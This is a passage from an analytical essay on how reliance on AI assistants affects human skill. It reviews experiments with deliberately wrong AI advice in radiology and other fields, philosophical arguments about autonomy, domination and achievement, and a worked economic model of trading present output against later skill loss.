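A more direct way to test whether checking depends on skill is to give experts and novices wrong AI advice and see who rejects it. Few experiments have done this, and most of them concern medical diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest one, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

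The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists gave the correct rating. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often they would be correct overall with an AI that was right 70% of the time, as it was on the last 40 mammograms, or 99% of the time.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall, AI right 70% of the time | Overall, AI right 99% of the time |
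|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 81% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Experience therefore adds nearly ten percentage points to accuracy with the less reliable AI and under three with the more reliable one. This assumes that people respond to a suggestion the same way however reliable the system is. In practice they would probably trust the better system more and catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

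Two other experiments had similar results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants combined. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections. The researchers calculated a ratio that is above 1 when AI advice tends to mislead people into a wrong diagnosis. It was 1.4 for medical students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for doctors with at least eleven years of practice.

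But checking well also means accepting correct advice, and experts are not always better at that. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon their own correct diagnosis, and non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* likewise concludes that AI support could help inexperienced clinicians most, provided it is accurate. Its participants diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong.

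Expertise alone is also not enough to catch an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were off by four points. Brookings cites an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on a task that the AI could not solve, and attributes this to their lack of expertise in the subject. That may be right, but the figure comes from comparing consultants with and without AI, so it can't show that people with more expertise would have resisted the bad advice.

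Another limitation is that none of the comparisons of experts with novices follows the same people as their skill fades. A radiologist with twenty years' experience who has come to rely on AI may keep much of what sets her apart from a novice. There is decent evidence that skill helps people reject wrong advice, at least in medical diagnosis, but hardly any on how much of that protection they lose by using AI.

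### Learning to check without learning to do

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to make it, and anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku is correct, even if solving it would have taken them half an hour. For tasks like these, losing the ability to do the work doesn't reduce the ability to check it.

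In other tasks, checking means partly redoing the work, or at least comparing the answer with what the checker already knows. Students with better numeracy were more likely to notice the rigged calculator's errors, and students seem to have been better at rejecting words added to their saved lists when they had tried to remember the lists. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) gives a small example from science. A language model gave the wrong order for some equipment tests, and a scientist in the field noticed but a developer of the system did not. The developer presumably knew more about how language models go wrong, but that didn't help them find this error.

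Teachers may be able to train people to check AI work without first training them to do everything by hand. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code, so that students have to inspect, test and repair it. This is better practice than ordinary use of a reliable assistant, which may make no errors for days. Some of the hospital staff invented simpler exercises. One physicist had his team bet a coffee each week on who could best predict the AI program's output before running it, and a colleague made at least one plan a week without the program.

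Training of this kind should work best when errors come in familiar types, such as wrong units, invented references or loops that run one time too many. Bainbridge warned that practice in recognising known faults is not enough to prepare people for unknown ones or to teach them what to do next. She also thought that making a real system fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors therefore belong in exercises. People also sometimes fail to check for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Caosun and Aral note that decades of research on automation have not found that experience or training reliably stops people from following a machine's incorrect advice.

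Learners face another problem, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls mis-skilling. Someone who learns a subject largely from an AI's answers may absorb its mistakes as facts. Checking more carefully won't help them find those mistakes later, because the wrong answer looks right to them. The review adds that an experienced clinician may know very little about a particular unusual condition, so even experts can be in the learner's position in some cases.

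### Having machines do the checking

A second AI system can also check the first, but it may have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this by giving AI reviewers code with known bugs. The reviewers caught textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, but missed some that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. In one, a program called for aircraft maintenance only when the plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either limit should have been enough.

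Detection rates for such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether a reviewer could work out the convention from the code. Sometimes the AI raised a plausible but unrelated concern and missed the real violation. Reviewers from different model families produced the same range, so adding a review by another company's model did not fully solve the problem. Writing the convention down as a specification does help, because software can then use it to test the code. The person who writes the specification needs to know the maintenance rules but no longer has to find the faulty line.

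Machine checking therefore makes some skills dispensable and leaves others as important as before. It works best when people can state exactly what counts as correct, as in a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A program can verify every step of such a proof, and a person need only confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Machine checking works much less well for legal strategy or a eulogy. Radiation planning lies in between. Software can test whether a plan exceeds a dose limit, but Ehsan and colleagues point out that five different plans may all be valid for a tumour, depending on what the patient needs.

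### When the assistant is better than the person checking it

If an AI system is more accurate than the best people, a human check may add nothing or do harm. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study in which ChatGPT alone outperformed physicians on diagnostic cases, while physicians who used ChatGPT did no better than those who didn't. Caosun and Aral cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies that found people and AI together did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two did alone, though they did better when creating content. Even in the mammogram study, when the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the wrong rating nearly a fifth of the time.

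Bainbridge saw this difficulty too. Companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", and practising the old job would not enable the operator to do it.

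However, an assistant that is better on average may still be wrong in cases that a person would get right. Suppose an AI diagnoses 95 patients in 100 correctly and a doctor diagnoses 85, including 3 of the 5 that the AI gets wrong. The AI is then right about 13 patients whom the doctor gets wrong. If she always accepts the AI's answer, 95 patients get the right diagnosis. If she overrules it in half of the 16 cases where only one of them is right, and chooses those cases no better than chance, the number falls to 90. Her skill can add up to 3 correct diagnoses, but only if she can tell when her own diagnosis is more likely to be right than the AI's.

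As assistants improve, losing the ability to check them should matter less. If an assistant makes an error in one task in twenty and the user catches 60% of the errors, 2% of tasks end in a missed error. If the error rate falls to one in 200, only 0.5% do, even if nobody checks. Keeping the 60% catch rate would reduce that to 0.2%, which is worth the effort only if a missed error is very harmful.

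Unaided skill therefore adds little to tasks such as choosing a chess move, where the best programs are far stronger than any person and the rules never change. It adds more where new kinds of cases keep appearing. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to maintain a skill once AI is near perfect in almost all circumstances, but they doubt that AI will reach that point in medicine, because a new virus can produce symptoms that no system has learned from. Someone also has to establish that an assistant is that accurate, which usually takes people who can recognise a right answer without its help. A small group of testers can do that for everyone else, so it isn't a reason for every user to stay in practice.

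## Autonomy and the worth of being able to do it oneself

Suppose an assistant never goes down and never makes a mistake worth catching. A person whose skill has faded would then produce as much as any other user. Many people would still feel that something was missing, though for different reasons. Some think people who lean on AI stop making their own choices. Others worry about the power of the companies that run it, or think doing things oneself is part of a good life.

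### Choosing for reasons of one's own

Danaher tests the worry about choice using the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy. A person must choose on grounds they can understand, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

Someone who follows every recommendation without knowing why it was made may fail the condition about understanding. Danaher thinks this is less common than critics suppose. If an assistant makes several suggestions, the user still has to weigh them, and even a person who accepts a single suggestion usually has an understandable reason for deferring. In his view, the serious problem begins only when people defer automatically. In a recent theory, Shaw and Nave call something similar "cognitive surrender". *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as treating AI as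 a third system that can supplement or replace both intuition and deliberation.

Danaher's answer works for choosing a route across town, but less well for choosing goals. A patient who trusts her surgeon can let him choose the stitches. But whether she should have the operation at all depends on how much pain she would accept for another few years of gardening, and he can't know that from his skill as a surgeon.

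Losing a skill removes the option of doing the job oneself. But Raz holds that autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, and someone who can't bake bread still has plenty. Danaher adds that an assistant can make choosing easier by narrowing thousands of films down to a few, although he admits that the evidence on whether having too many options stops people from choosing is mixed.

Manipulation worries Danaher more, since most assistants come from for-profit companies. A canteen can steer people towards fruit by putting it at eye level. An assistant can go further by continually rearranging the options to suit what it has learned about one person, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". Danaher sees this as a difference of degree, and points out that nobody's preferences are wholly their own work.

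This problem can arise even when the assistant makes no mistakes. If two hotels suit a traveller equally well and the assistant always recommends the one that pays a commission, there is no error for her to catch. If she often books her own hotels, she might eventually notice the pattern, but a law requiring companies to disclose commissions would protect her better.

Krakauer, who sorted tools into complementary and competitive ones, has a broader fear that recommendation algorithms weaken people's ability to explore options and exercise judgment. He compares them to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which makes some of Odysseus's crew stop wanting to go home, and he has to force them back to the ships. Danaher advises users to rely on their own sense of whether a technology makes them happy, because nobody else is in a better position to judge. But the men who ate the lotus would have said they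 were happy, so asking them how they felt wouldn't have revealed that they had lost something when they stopped caring about home.

But people also stop caring about things because they grow up or have children, and we don't usually think this makes them less free. A better test is whether they would still accept the change once they knew what had caused it. A woman who realises that navigation software has left her unable to find her way around her own town can decide that she doesn't mind, or start switching it off. Krakauer's story is a reason to ask people whether they would accept such a change, but it isn't evidence of how they would answer.

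### Habits inside the head and outside it

Danaher also has a more general reply to people who fear thoughtless reliance on machines. Much of what people do is already thoughtless. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear without the conscious thought a learner needs. If it is bad for a machine to spare us conscious thought, it should also be bad for a habit to do so, yet hardly anyone objects to habits. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. His example is a man who automatically says "I love you" back to his partner. If the words matter because he consciously means them at that moment, his automatic reply is worth no more than one sent by an app.

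Danaher considers three responses a critic could give. She could accept that thoughtlessness is equally bad whether it comes from habit or from software. She could say that people control their habits better than they control a company's software, though society also instils many habits, such as deference to people of higher rank. Or she could favour habits because they have deeper biological and cultural roots, but Danaher thinks this reason won't satisfy anyone who wants an explicit justification.

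In *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity* (2019), Bauer and Dubljević reply that people's automatic responses are not equivalent to an assistant's. They argue that people's automatic responses are essential to their sense of autonomy. People approve of some of these on reflection, acquire others through socialisation, and inherit others through evolution. An assistant's automatic responses may serve someone else. For example, navigation software may direct a driver to a particular business because of a contract.

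That example shows that it matters whose interests a routine serves, but not that it matters whether the routine is inside the head. Parents can train a child to serve the parents' interests, and a navigation program with no sponsors can serve only the driver's.

A more important difference is whether the person can take over. An experienced driver who is daydreaming will brake when a child runs into the road, and can go back to thinking about gears on an icy hill. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, calls this agential control, which includes the ability to adjust an action as it unfolds. Someone who has lost the skill for an outsourced task can stop the software but can't do the task themselves. Skill loss therefore reduces a person's control, which Danaher's comparison with habits leaves out. But this hardly matters for a task the person would never want to take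 over, such as sorting last month's spending into categories.

### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with their choices. A slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes still depends on the master's permission and has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has this kind of unchecked power over a person. His view belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy.

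People who can't do their jobs without an AI assistant are in a much milder version of this position. On Pettit's view, it matters that the company behind the assistant could raise the price or cut them off, even if it never does. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, imagines a chatbot companion announcing that its user has run out of tokens. To get more affection, the user has to buy a more expensive plan and accept new terms.

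The running example shows what this power might cost users. The assistant raises the value of a skilled person's work from 100 to 130 per task, so they would pay up to 30 for it. Someone whose faded skill is worth only 80 alone would pay up to 50. If the price is 45, the person with faded skill keeps 85 per task. That is 15 less than if they had never used AI, but they still pay because they would make only 80 without the assistant. Losing the skill can cost them up to 20 per task, even if the assistant works perfectly every time. They won't keep paying this much for long if they can relearn the skill in a few weeks, but they might if relearning takes years.

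Competition also limits the price. If several companies sell equally good assistants for 10 and switching is easy, everyone pays about 10, whatever their skill. Danaher accepts that a few companies control much of this technology, but gives three reasons not to worry too much. Churches and states once had at least as much influence over people's choices. A few well-known companies are easier to hold to account, as the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook to influence voters showed. And people can use smaller assistants for particular tasks.

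In *Brainrot*, however, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) say that large companies are effectively monopolising generative AI and have no apparent economic incentive to encourage people to use it less. Danaher's comparison with the medieval church does little to answer this concern, because someone can have more freedom than a medieval peasant and still be overcharged. His point about smaller assistants is stronger, provided they are good enough to replace the one the person relies on.

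People who keep a skill may also protect those who don't from higher prices. Suppose a single company has 100 customers who each need one task done, must charge them all the same price, and can serve them at no cost. If it charges 30, it keeps everyone and earns 3,000. If it charges 50, it keeps only those whose skill has faded, so the higher price earns more only if fewer than 40 customers have kept the skill. If more than 40 have, their ability to leave keeps the price down for everyone. One person who lets the skill fade makes almost no difference, but if many do, they can all end up paying more.

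Unaided skill also helps workers bargain with their employers. A translator who can do good work without her employer's software can more easily turn down a poor offer. Losing that ability weakens her position, but keeping it may not be enough to protect her. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, says that gains from AI may reduce the value of individual expertise. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) give the example of Uber, whose software finds the customers and plans the route. A taxi driver who has memorised the city's streets now competes with people who don't need to know them, so she has lost bargaining power even though she has kept her skill, and more practice won't restore it.

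The domination argument is therefore only partly an argument for keeping skills. Most households depend completely on a water company, and few people think each family should dig a well. It makes more sense to regulate what the company charges and when it can cut people off. Pettit objects to unchecked power, which laws, competitors and trade unions can check. Where those checks are weak, being able to do the work oneself is a useful protection, though keeping the skill often takes a lot of time and effort.

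### Why willpower may not be enough

The views discussed so far leave people more or less free to decide whether to keep a skill. Ferdman argues that this expects too much of individuals. She distinguishes ordinary skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities: to know, create, form meaningful relationships, and use one's willpower. Technology has always made some ordinary skills obsolete, often harmlessly. But she thinks losing a core capacity is always bad, because exercising these capacities is part of living well.

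On Ferdman's account, people develop these capacities slowly, by practicing and by learning from others both how to do something and why it is worth doing. If most of the adults around a child stop valuing careful argument, the child has few people to learn it from and little reason to try. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers people few invitations to exercise their capacities. She thinks only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she borrows, could be expected to overcome such an environment through willpower alone.

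Her main example is an assistant that plans its user's life. She describes Sunsama, a scheduling app that gathers a person's tasks, fits them into the day, moves them when something overruns, and reminds the person to take breaks. She worries about an assistant that also acts as life coach, moral adviser and companion, so that its user follows plans rather than forms them, though she does not object to a sophisticated calendar. She holds that following the assistant's plan is not as good as forming one's own, even if the plan is sound and fits the user's values. A user who asks an assistant instead of a friend can also miss a chance to deepen the friendship.

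The distinction between skills and capacities is useful, but it makes the withdrawal tests less relevant to Ferdman's case, because they mostly measured ordinary skills such as adding fractions, using a Python library or spotting polyps. The result closest to a core capacity is the claim by Liu and colleagues that AI reduces persistence. Reduced persistence would be a weakening of the will in Ferdman's sense, but their evidence for the claim was thin. Ferdman cites other research on critical thinking, and she openly presents much of her argument about assistants as conditional.

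Her point about accumulation is more persuasive. A washing machine takes over one chore and leaves people with many other things to do. An assistant that writes, plans, navigates and decides could simultaneously take away many opportunities to exercise judgment, and an experiment on one task would not detect that.

There is little technical research on the question. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and Anthropic's researchers have since published the study of programmers learning Trio.

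Ferdman wants designers to build assistants as temporary aids that help people plan for themselves. These assistants could set time limits, suggest unexpected options and encourage users to spend time with other people. Users can already ask a chatbot for some of this, but she doubts that many will.

### Reaching the summit by helicopter

The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds that an achievement requires a person to bring about a result competently, through a difficult process. Reaching the summit of Everest is an achievement for someone who climbs it but not for someone who arrives by helicopter, although both enjoy the same view.

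Danaher and Nyholm adapt Bradford's account of achievement to work. They judge an achievement by the value of what the person produced, how far it resulted from their own actions rather than luck, how much effort, time and attention they put in, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. An Amazon warehouse worker who collects orders along a route chosen by an algorithm may work very hard, but has little room for creativity or foresight. People who design the product and direct the machines keep more of the achievement, but few workers get such jobs, and even those who do can lose some of it. AlphaGo's designers, for example, built the program but did not work out its winning moves.

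Danaher and Nyholm open with the Go champion Lee Sedol. He announced his retirement three years after losing to AlphaGo, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. His case is about losing status to a machine rather than losing a skill, since AlphaGo did not make him worse at Go. More practice would not have changed his mind. Other people respond differently, and still enjoy beating each other at chess even though programs have been stronger than the best players for decades.

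Achievement depends more on using a skill than on having it. A novelist who has AI write her chapters achieves less as a writer, even if she could have written them herself. Losing the ability takes nothing further from her unless she wants to write again, in which case she would need it.

Difficulty doesn't always make something a greater achievement. Danaher and Nyholm say people can't earn more praise by making a task harder for arbitrary reasons, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. Filling in a tax return by hand when software would do it correctly is mostly extra trouble. Running 26 miles is also slower than taking the bus, but marathon runners value the running itself. So losing a skill deprives a person of achievements only in activities where they value the doing as well as the result.

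AI can also make new achievements possible. A retired teacher who has never programmed might use it to build an app for her choir. She can't take credit for the code, but she may have decided what the singers needed, tested a dozen versions and persuaded them to use it. Danaher and Nyholm show how achievement can disappear from particular jobs, but not that people will achieve less overall.

Understanding is harder to delegate, because an assistant can understand a subject without its user understanding it. Danaher describes an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues that used a puzzle about getting missionaries safely across a river. People solved it faster at first if their software showed them which moves were allowed, but those without these prompts later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

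Boyd contrasts two views of why this might matter. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage". In 1894 Frederick Douglass, speaking at a new school for the descendants of freed slaves, said that denying people education denied them the means of freedom. An assistant that always supplied the right answer would satisfy someone who wanted only the competitive advantage, but not someone who wanted to understand the world for its own sake.

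But a person can understand a subject without practising every skill in it, and can learn from an AI, as some of the Middlebury students seem to have done. So the value of understanding is a better reason to ask an assistant for explanations than to avoid using one.

### Deciding what to keep

Many people respond that they can choose for themselves which skills to keep. Rao's *‘Deskilling’* quotes The Atlantic's advice to "resist the tug of sentimentality" about abilities that technology has made obsolete. This is good advice for an adult who knows what a skill was like and has no further use for it. It doesn't help a child who has never learned the skill, or an employee whose boss requires the software. And if everyone else gives up a skill, a person who wants to keep it may struggle to find a teacher.

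People also depend on each other. Danaher's accountant does his tax returns, and few people would call him less autonomous for it. Boyd's council starts from the view that humans are "rational and dependent animals" who become autonomous through their relationships. So AI assistance can't be objectionable merely because people depend on it. But most people depend on many others, some of whom depend on them in return. An accountant who doubles her fees loses clients to other accountants, while a company that runs the only suitable assistant can change the terms for millions of people at once.

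Help from AI gives some people more control over their lives. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir on people short of money or time, which suggests that the shortage takes up their attention and leaves less for anything else. One study linked low income to a deficit of up to 15 IQ points. That result is striking enough to need replicating before anyone relies on the number, but the basic point doesn't depend on it. A mother with two jobs who uses an assistant to claim a benefit would probably never have finished the form without it. The money and the free evening probably give her more real choices than being good at forms would have.

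Danaher's own rule is that people should probably avoid AI assistance if the task is valuable in itself, relying on AI is likely to weaken a wide range of their abilities, and the practical benefits are slight. Because all three conditions must hold, the rule applies in very few cases. A poet who loves writing but earns far more by having AI produce greeting-card verses could keep using it for them, though she might want to write her own poems without it. At the end of the paper, Danaher gives a more cautious version, which is that people should maintain their own abilities if a task's main value is intrinsic or if they run a high risk of losing the assistant. His separate rule for choices is that people should avoid an assistant if the options are few and they find the company's motives or power abhorrent.

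He leaves individuals and social norms to settle which tasks are valuable in themselves. That seems right for achievement. A man who misses playing the piano has lost something that his neighbour, who hated her lessons, has not.

The arguments about choice and power don't depend on whether people value the skill. Someone who can no longer judge what they want from life is worse off even if they are content, although forgetting long division doesn't put anyone in that position. A company can also overcharge people who never enjoyed the work, but only if they have no good alternative, no legal protection and no quick way to relearn the skill. Ferdman would also count the loss of any core capacity as a harm, whether or not the person values it. People who don't share her view of a good life can reasonably ask for evidence that using an assistant weakens those capacities, and the experiments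 so far provide very little.

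## Modelling the trade between output now and skill later

The running example compares people at a single moment, after one of them has lost some skill, so it leaves out timing. An assistant raises a person's output on the first day, while their skill may take years to fade. Someone who has had several years of higher output may not mind ending up slightly behind. Caosun and Aral built a model that weighs the early gain against the later loss.

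### The equations

In the model, a person hands a share u of their work to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Someone with skill S then produces

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first term is the work the person still does alone. The second is the work they do with AI, which includes the skill-neutral gain α and the skill-dependent gain β, multiplied by the person's skill. The γ term means that each further piece of work handed to the AI brings less benefit than the last.

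Skill changes over time at the rate

dS/dt = κ × (S_max × (1 − u) − S)

S_max is the skill the person would have if they did all the work alone, and κ is the rate at which skill adjusts. If someone permanently hands over a quarter of their work, their skill moves towards three quarters of S_max. If κ is 0.3 a year, it gets halfway there in 2.3 years.

The discount rate, δ, measures how much less future output counts than present output. At a rate of 0.1, output a year from now counts about a tenth less than output today, and producing one unit a year forever is worth 10 units today. Caosun and Aral use this rate for a worker planning a ten-year career.

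The model is simplest when β is 1. A point of skill then adds as much to work done with AI as to work done alone, so losing a point lowers output by the same amount however much the person uses AI. This resembles the version of the running example in which AI adds 30 to whatever the person can do unaided.

### A worker who ends up behind and still gains

Suppose S_max, α, β and γ are all 1, κ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, and the worker starts with full skill. The results below are calculated from Caosun and Aral's formulas, not quoted from their paper.

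The worker first has to decide how much to hand over. Each extra 1% of her work that she gives to AI for good will eventually cost her 0.01 of skill. Because the loss builds up slowly, it counts only κ/(κ + δ), or three quarters, as much as an immediate loss would. She should therefore keep handing over work as long as the AI adds more than 0.75 per unit. The first piece adds α, which is 1, and the next piece always adds 1 − 2u, which falls to 0.75 when u is 0.125. In general, the best use when β is 1 is

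u = (α − S_max × κ / (κ + δ)) / (2γ)

So she gives an eighth of her work to AI. The table compares her with someone who never uses AI and produces 1 every year.

| Years of AI use | Unaided performance | Assisted performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.109 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 1.035 |
| 7 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.985 |

Her output jumps by 11%, falls back to its old level after about seven years, and settles at 0.984. In a withdrawal test in year 20, she would be 12.5% behind someone who had never used AI. Even with her assistant, she would be nearly 2% behind. Yet her discounted total is 10.16, compared with 10 without AI, because the AI's contribution adds 1.09 over the whole period and the lost skill subtracts 0.94. So using AI can be the right choice even if a person loses unaided skill and ends up producing less with AI than they once did alone.

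Discounting affects this result. If the worker counted every year equally, she would still come out ahead over a 20-year career, by about a tenth of a year's output, but over 40 years she would come out behind, by about a fifth of a year's output.

She would also have no reason to stop using AI in year 20. If she did, her output would drop at once from 0.985 to 0.875, and she would need about seven years of practice to get back to where she was. Her discounted total from that point would be 9.69 if she stopped and 9.84 if she continued.

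Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss, meaning that using AI is worthwhile overall but leaves long-run output below the level without AI. With these numbers, it happens when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below 0.75 the worker doesn't use AI, and above 1.25 she ends up producing more than she would have without it. Catrinescu (2026) recomputed both thresholds in *The Capability Transfer* and got the same values.

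A better AI can lower the worker's skill while raising her output. Suppose α is 1.3 instead of 1. The worker now hands over 27.5% of her work, so her unaided performance eventually falls to 0.725, but her long-run output with AI is 1.007. Her deficit in a withdrawal test would be more than twice as large as with the weaker AI, although she is better off with the stronger one, both in the long run and in total.

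### When somebody else decides

The worker herself would accept steady-state loss. A worse outcome is the *augmentation trap*, in which her discounted total is lower than if she had never used AI. This total uses her own discount rate and includes any separate value she places on her skill.

A fully informed worker who chooses for herself never falls into the trap, because she can always decline to use AI and will use it only if she expects to do at least as well as without it.

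But a manager often decides how much work goes to AI, and may care less about the worker's distant future. A manager who expects to stay three years gets the early gains and leaves before the worker has lost most of the skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, where β is 1.3, such a manager has the worker hand over 26% of her work, while a worker planning ten years ahead would hand over 14%.

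The next table applies different discount rates to the worked case. The last column uses the worker's own rate of 0.1 in every row, so any total below 10 indicates a trap.

| Planning horizon of whoever decides | Discount rate | Share handed to AI | Long-run unaided performance | Long-run assisted performance | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 33 years | 0.03 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.998 | 10.09 |
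| 10 years | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.984 | 10.16 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.931 | 9.97 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.852 | 9.48 |

The trap begins when the manager's discount rate passes 0.3. The three-year manager is just past that point, so the worker loses only 0.3% of her total, which she might never notice. Under the one-year manager she loses 5%. A manager can also be too patient for the worker, since in the first row she ends up slightly worse off than she would by her own choice.

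Managers may also ignore what the skill is worth to the worker outside the job. A programmer can more easily use her skill to get a better job in a city with many employers than in a company town. In the worked case, the worker's gain disappears once ω, the separate value of skill, exceeds one sixth. If she produces $60,000 worth of work a year, an ω of one sixth means her full skill is worth another $10,000 a year to her for other reasons. At that value, if she chose for herself, she would hand over half as much work to AI and still gain a little. She would stop using AI only if ω reached one third.

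Being fully informed matters even more than being patient. Suppose a worker doesn't realise that using AI affects her skill. She would hand over half of her work, her output would eventually fall to 0.75, and her total would be 8.75, even lower than her total under the one-year manager. The students who did worse after practising with a chatbot hadn't noticed anything wrong, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. A well-informed worker can also act like a short-sighted manager if her promotion depends on this quarter's results.

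Caosun and Aral suggest paying managers partly according to how their workers' skills develop over several years. They also suggest changing how people use the AI, for example by having junior lawyers write their own analysis before seeing the AI's. This gives up some output now, but it keeps the lawyers practising and makes the quality of the finished work depend more on their skill.

### Five kinds of job

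Jobs differ in how much AI adds and how much that depends on the user's skill. Caosun and Aral sort jobs into five regions according to α and β.

| Region | Work handed to AI | Long-run result compared with no AI | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Some | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
| III | All | Worse | Customer service scripts |
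| IV | Some | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | All | Better | Data entry, standard letters |

The examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured α and β for these jobs. A job can also move from one region to another if people use the AI differently.

"Worse" in the table describes only where the worker ends up. In Region III she loses all her skill and ends up producing less than before, but her discounted total output can still be higher than it would be without AI. Suppose γ is 0.15 and α is 1.1, with everything else as in the worked case. Her output nearly doubles to 1.95 at first, takes ten years to fall back to 1, and ends at 0.95. Her discounted total is 12, compared with 10 without AI. If she is choosing for herself and has no other use for the skill, this outcome is much better for her than the one in the worked case, even though she would fail a withdrawal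 test completely.

### When skilled and unskilled workers drift apart

If β is above 1, skilled people gain more from AI and use it more. This tends to correct itself, because heavy use lowers their skill, which makes them use AI less. If β is below 1, the least skilled gain most from AI and hand over the most work. They then learn less, which makes AI even more attractive to them, while their experienced colleagues use it less and stay in practice.

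This feedback separates people permanently only if β is far enough below 1. In that case, Caosun and Aral conclude that people who start below some threshold lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. In their illustration, β is 0.3, potential skill is 5 and the threshold is about 1.67. If β is only a little below 1, everyone with the same potential still ends up with the same skill.

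However, the 1.67 threshold applies to a worker who looks only at current output. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.1 in this example. At that rate, a complete beginner who hands everything to AI produces 1.5 a year forever, for a discounted total of 15. If she never uses AI, she starts from nothing, but her discounted total is 25. A beginner who planned ahead would therefore never let her skill fall to zero. The example shows what can happen when somebody short-sighted decides or a beginner doesn't understand what she is giving up, but it doesn't show that the split is anyone's best plan. According to Catrinescu, Caosun and Aral have revised the paper since this April version, so the example may have changed.

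Even so, the illustration gives employers a good reason to think about when to introduce AI. A manager who judges everyone by this month's output would have beginners hand nearly all their work to AI, and in ten years the firm might have nobody to replace its experts.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral assume that AI use always reduces practice. That rules out results like the Middlebury trial, where students with AI learned more. They also leave out new skills people may gain from working with AI, such as judging its output. If either effect is large in a particular job, the model overstates the harm of using AI.

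The model also leaves out AI outages. Random outages would make little difference to the worked case, because on a day without AI the worker loses its help but gets a day's practice, so the gain from AI and the loss of skill both shrink. Outages at critical moments would matter more, but the model misses this because it counts every day's work equally.

The assumption that people forget as fast as they learn has a larger effect. If the worker in the worked case still hands over an eighth of her work but forgets half as fast as she learns, her skill settles at 0.93 and her long-run output at 1.04, so the steady-state loss disappears. If she forgets twice as fast as she learns, her long-run output is 0.89 and her discounted total is 9.38, which is lower than if she never used AI.

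Nobody has measured these rates for people who use AI at work. With κ at 0.3, someone who handed all their work to AI for three months would lose about 7% of their skill. In the Polish clinics, the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by about a fifth over three months, although they had used AI on only some days. A detection rate needn't fall in proportion to skill, but the gap suggests either that skill fades several times faster than Caosun and Aral assume or that much of the fall had another cause.

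Caosun and Aral compared one part of the model with existing experiments. They rated occupations by how much judgment the work requires, as a stand-in for β. The ratings separated three experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most from two in which it helped stronger workers most. This partly supports distinguishing α from β, but it doesn't test whether skill fades as it does in the model. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) proposes collecting the kind of data needed to test that, by combining long-term records of people's AI use with tests of their unaided performance. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe irreversible decline from AI use as still only a modelling hypothesis.

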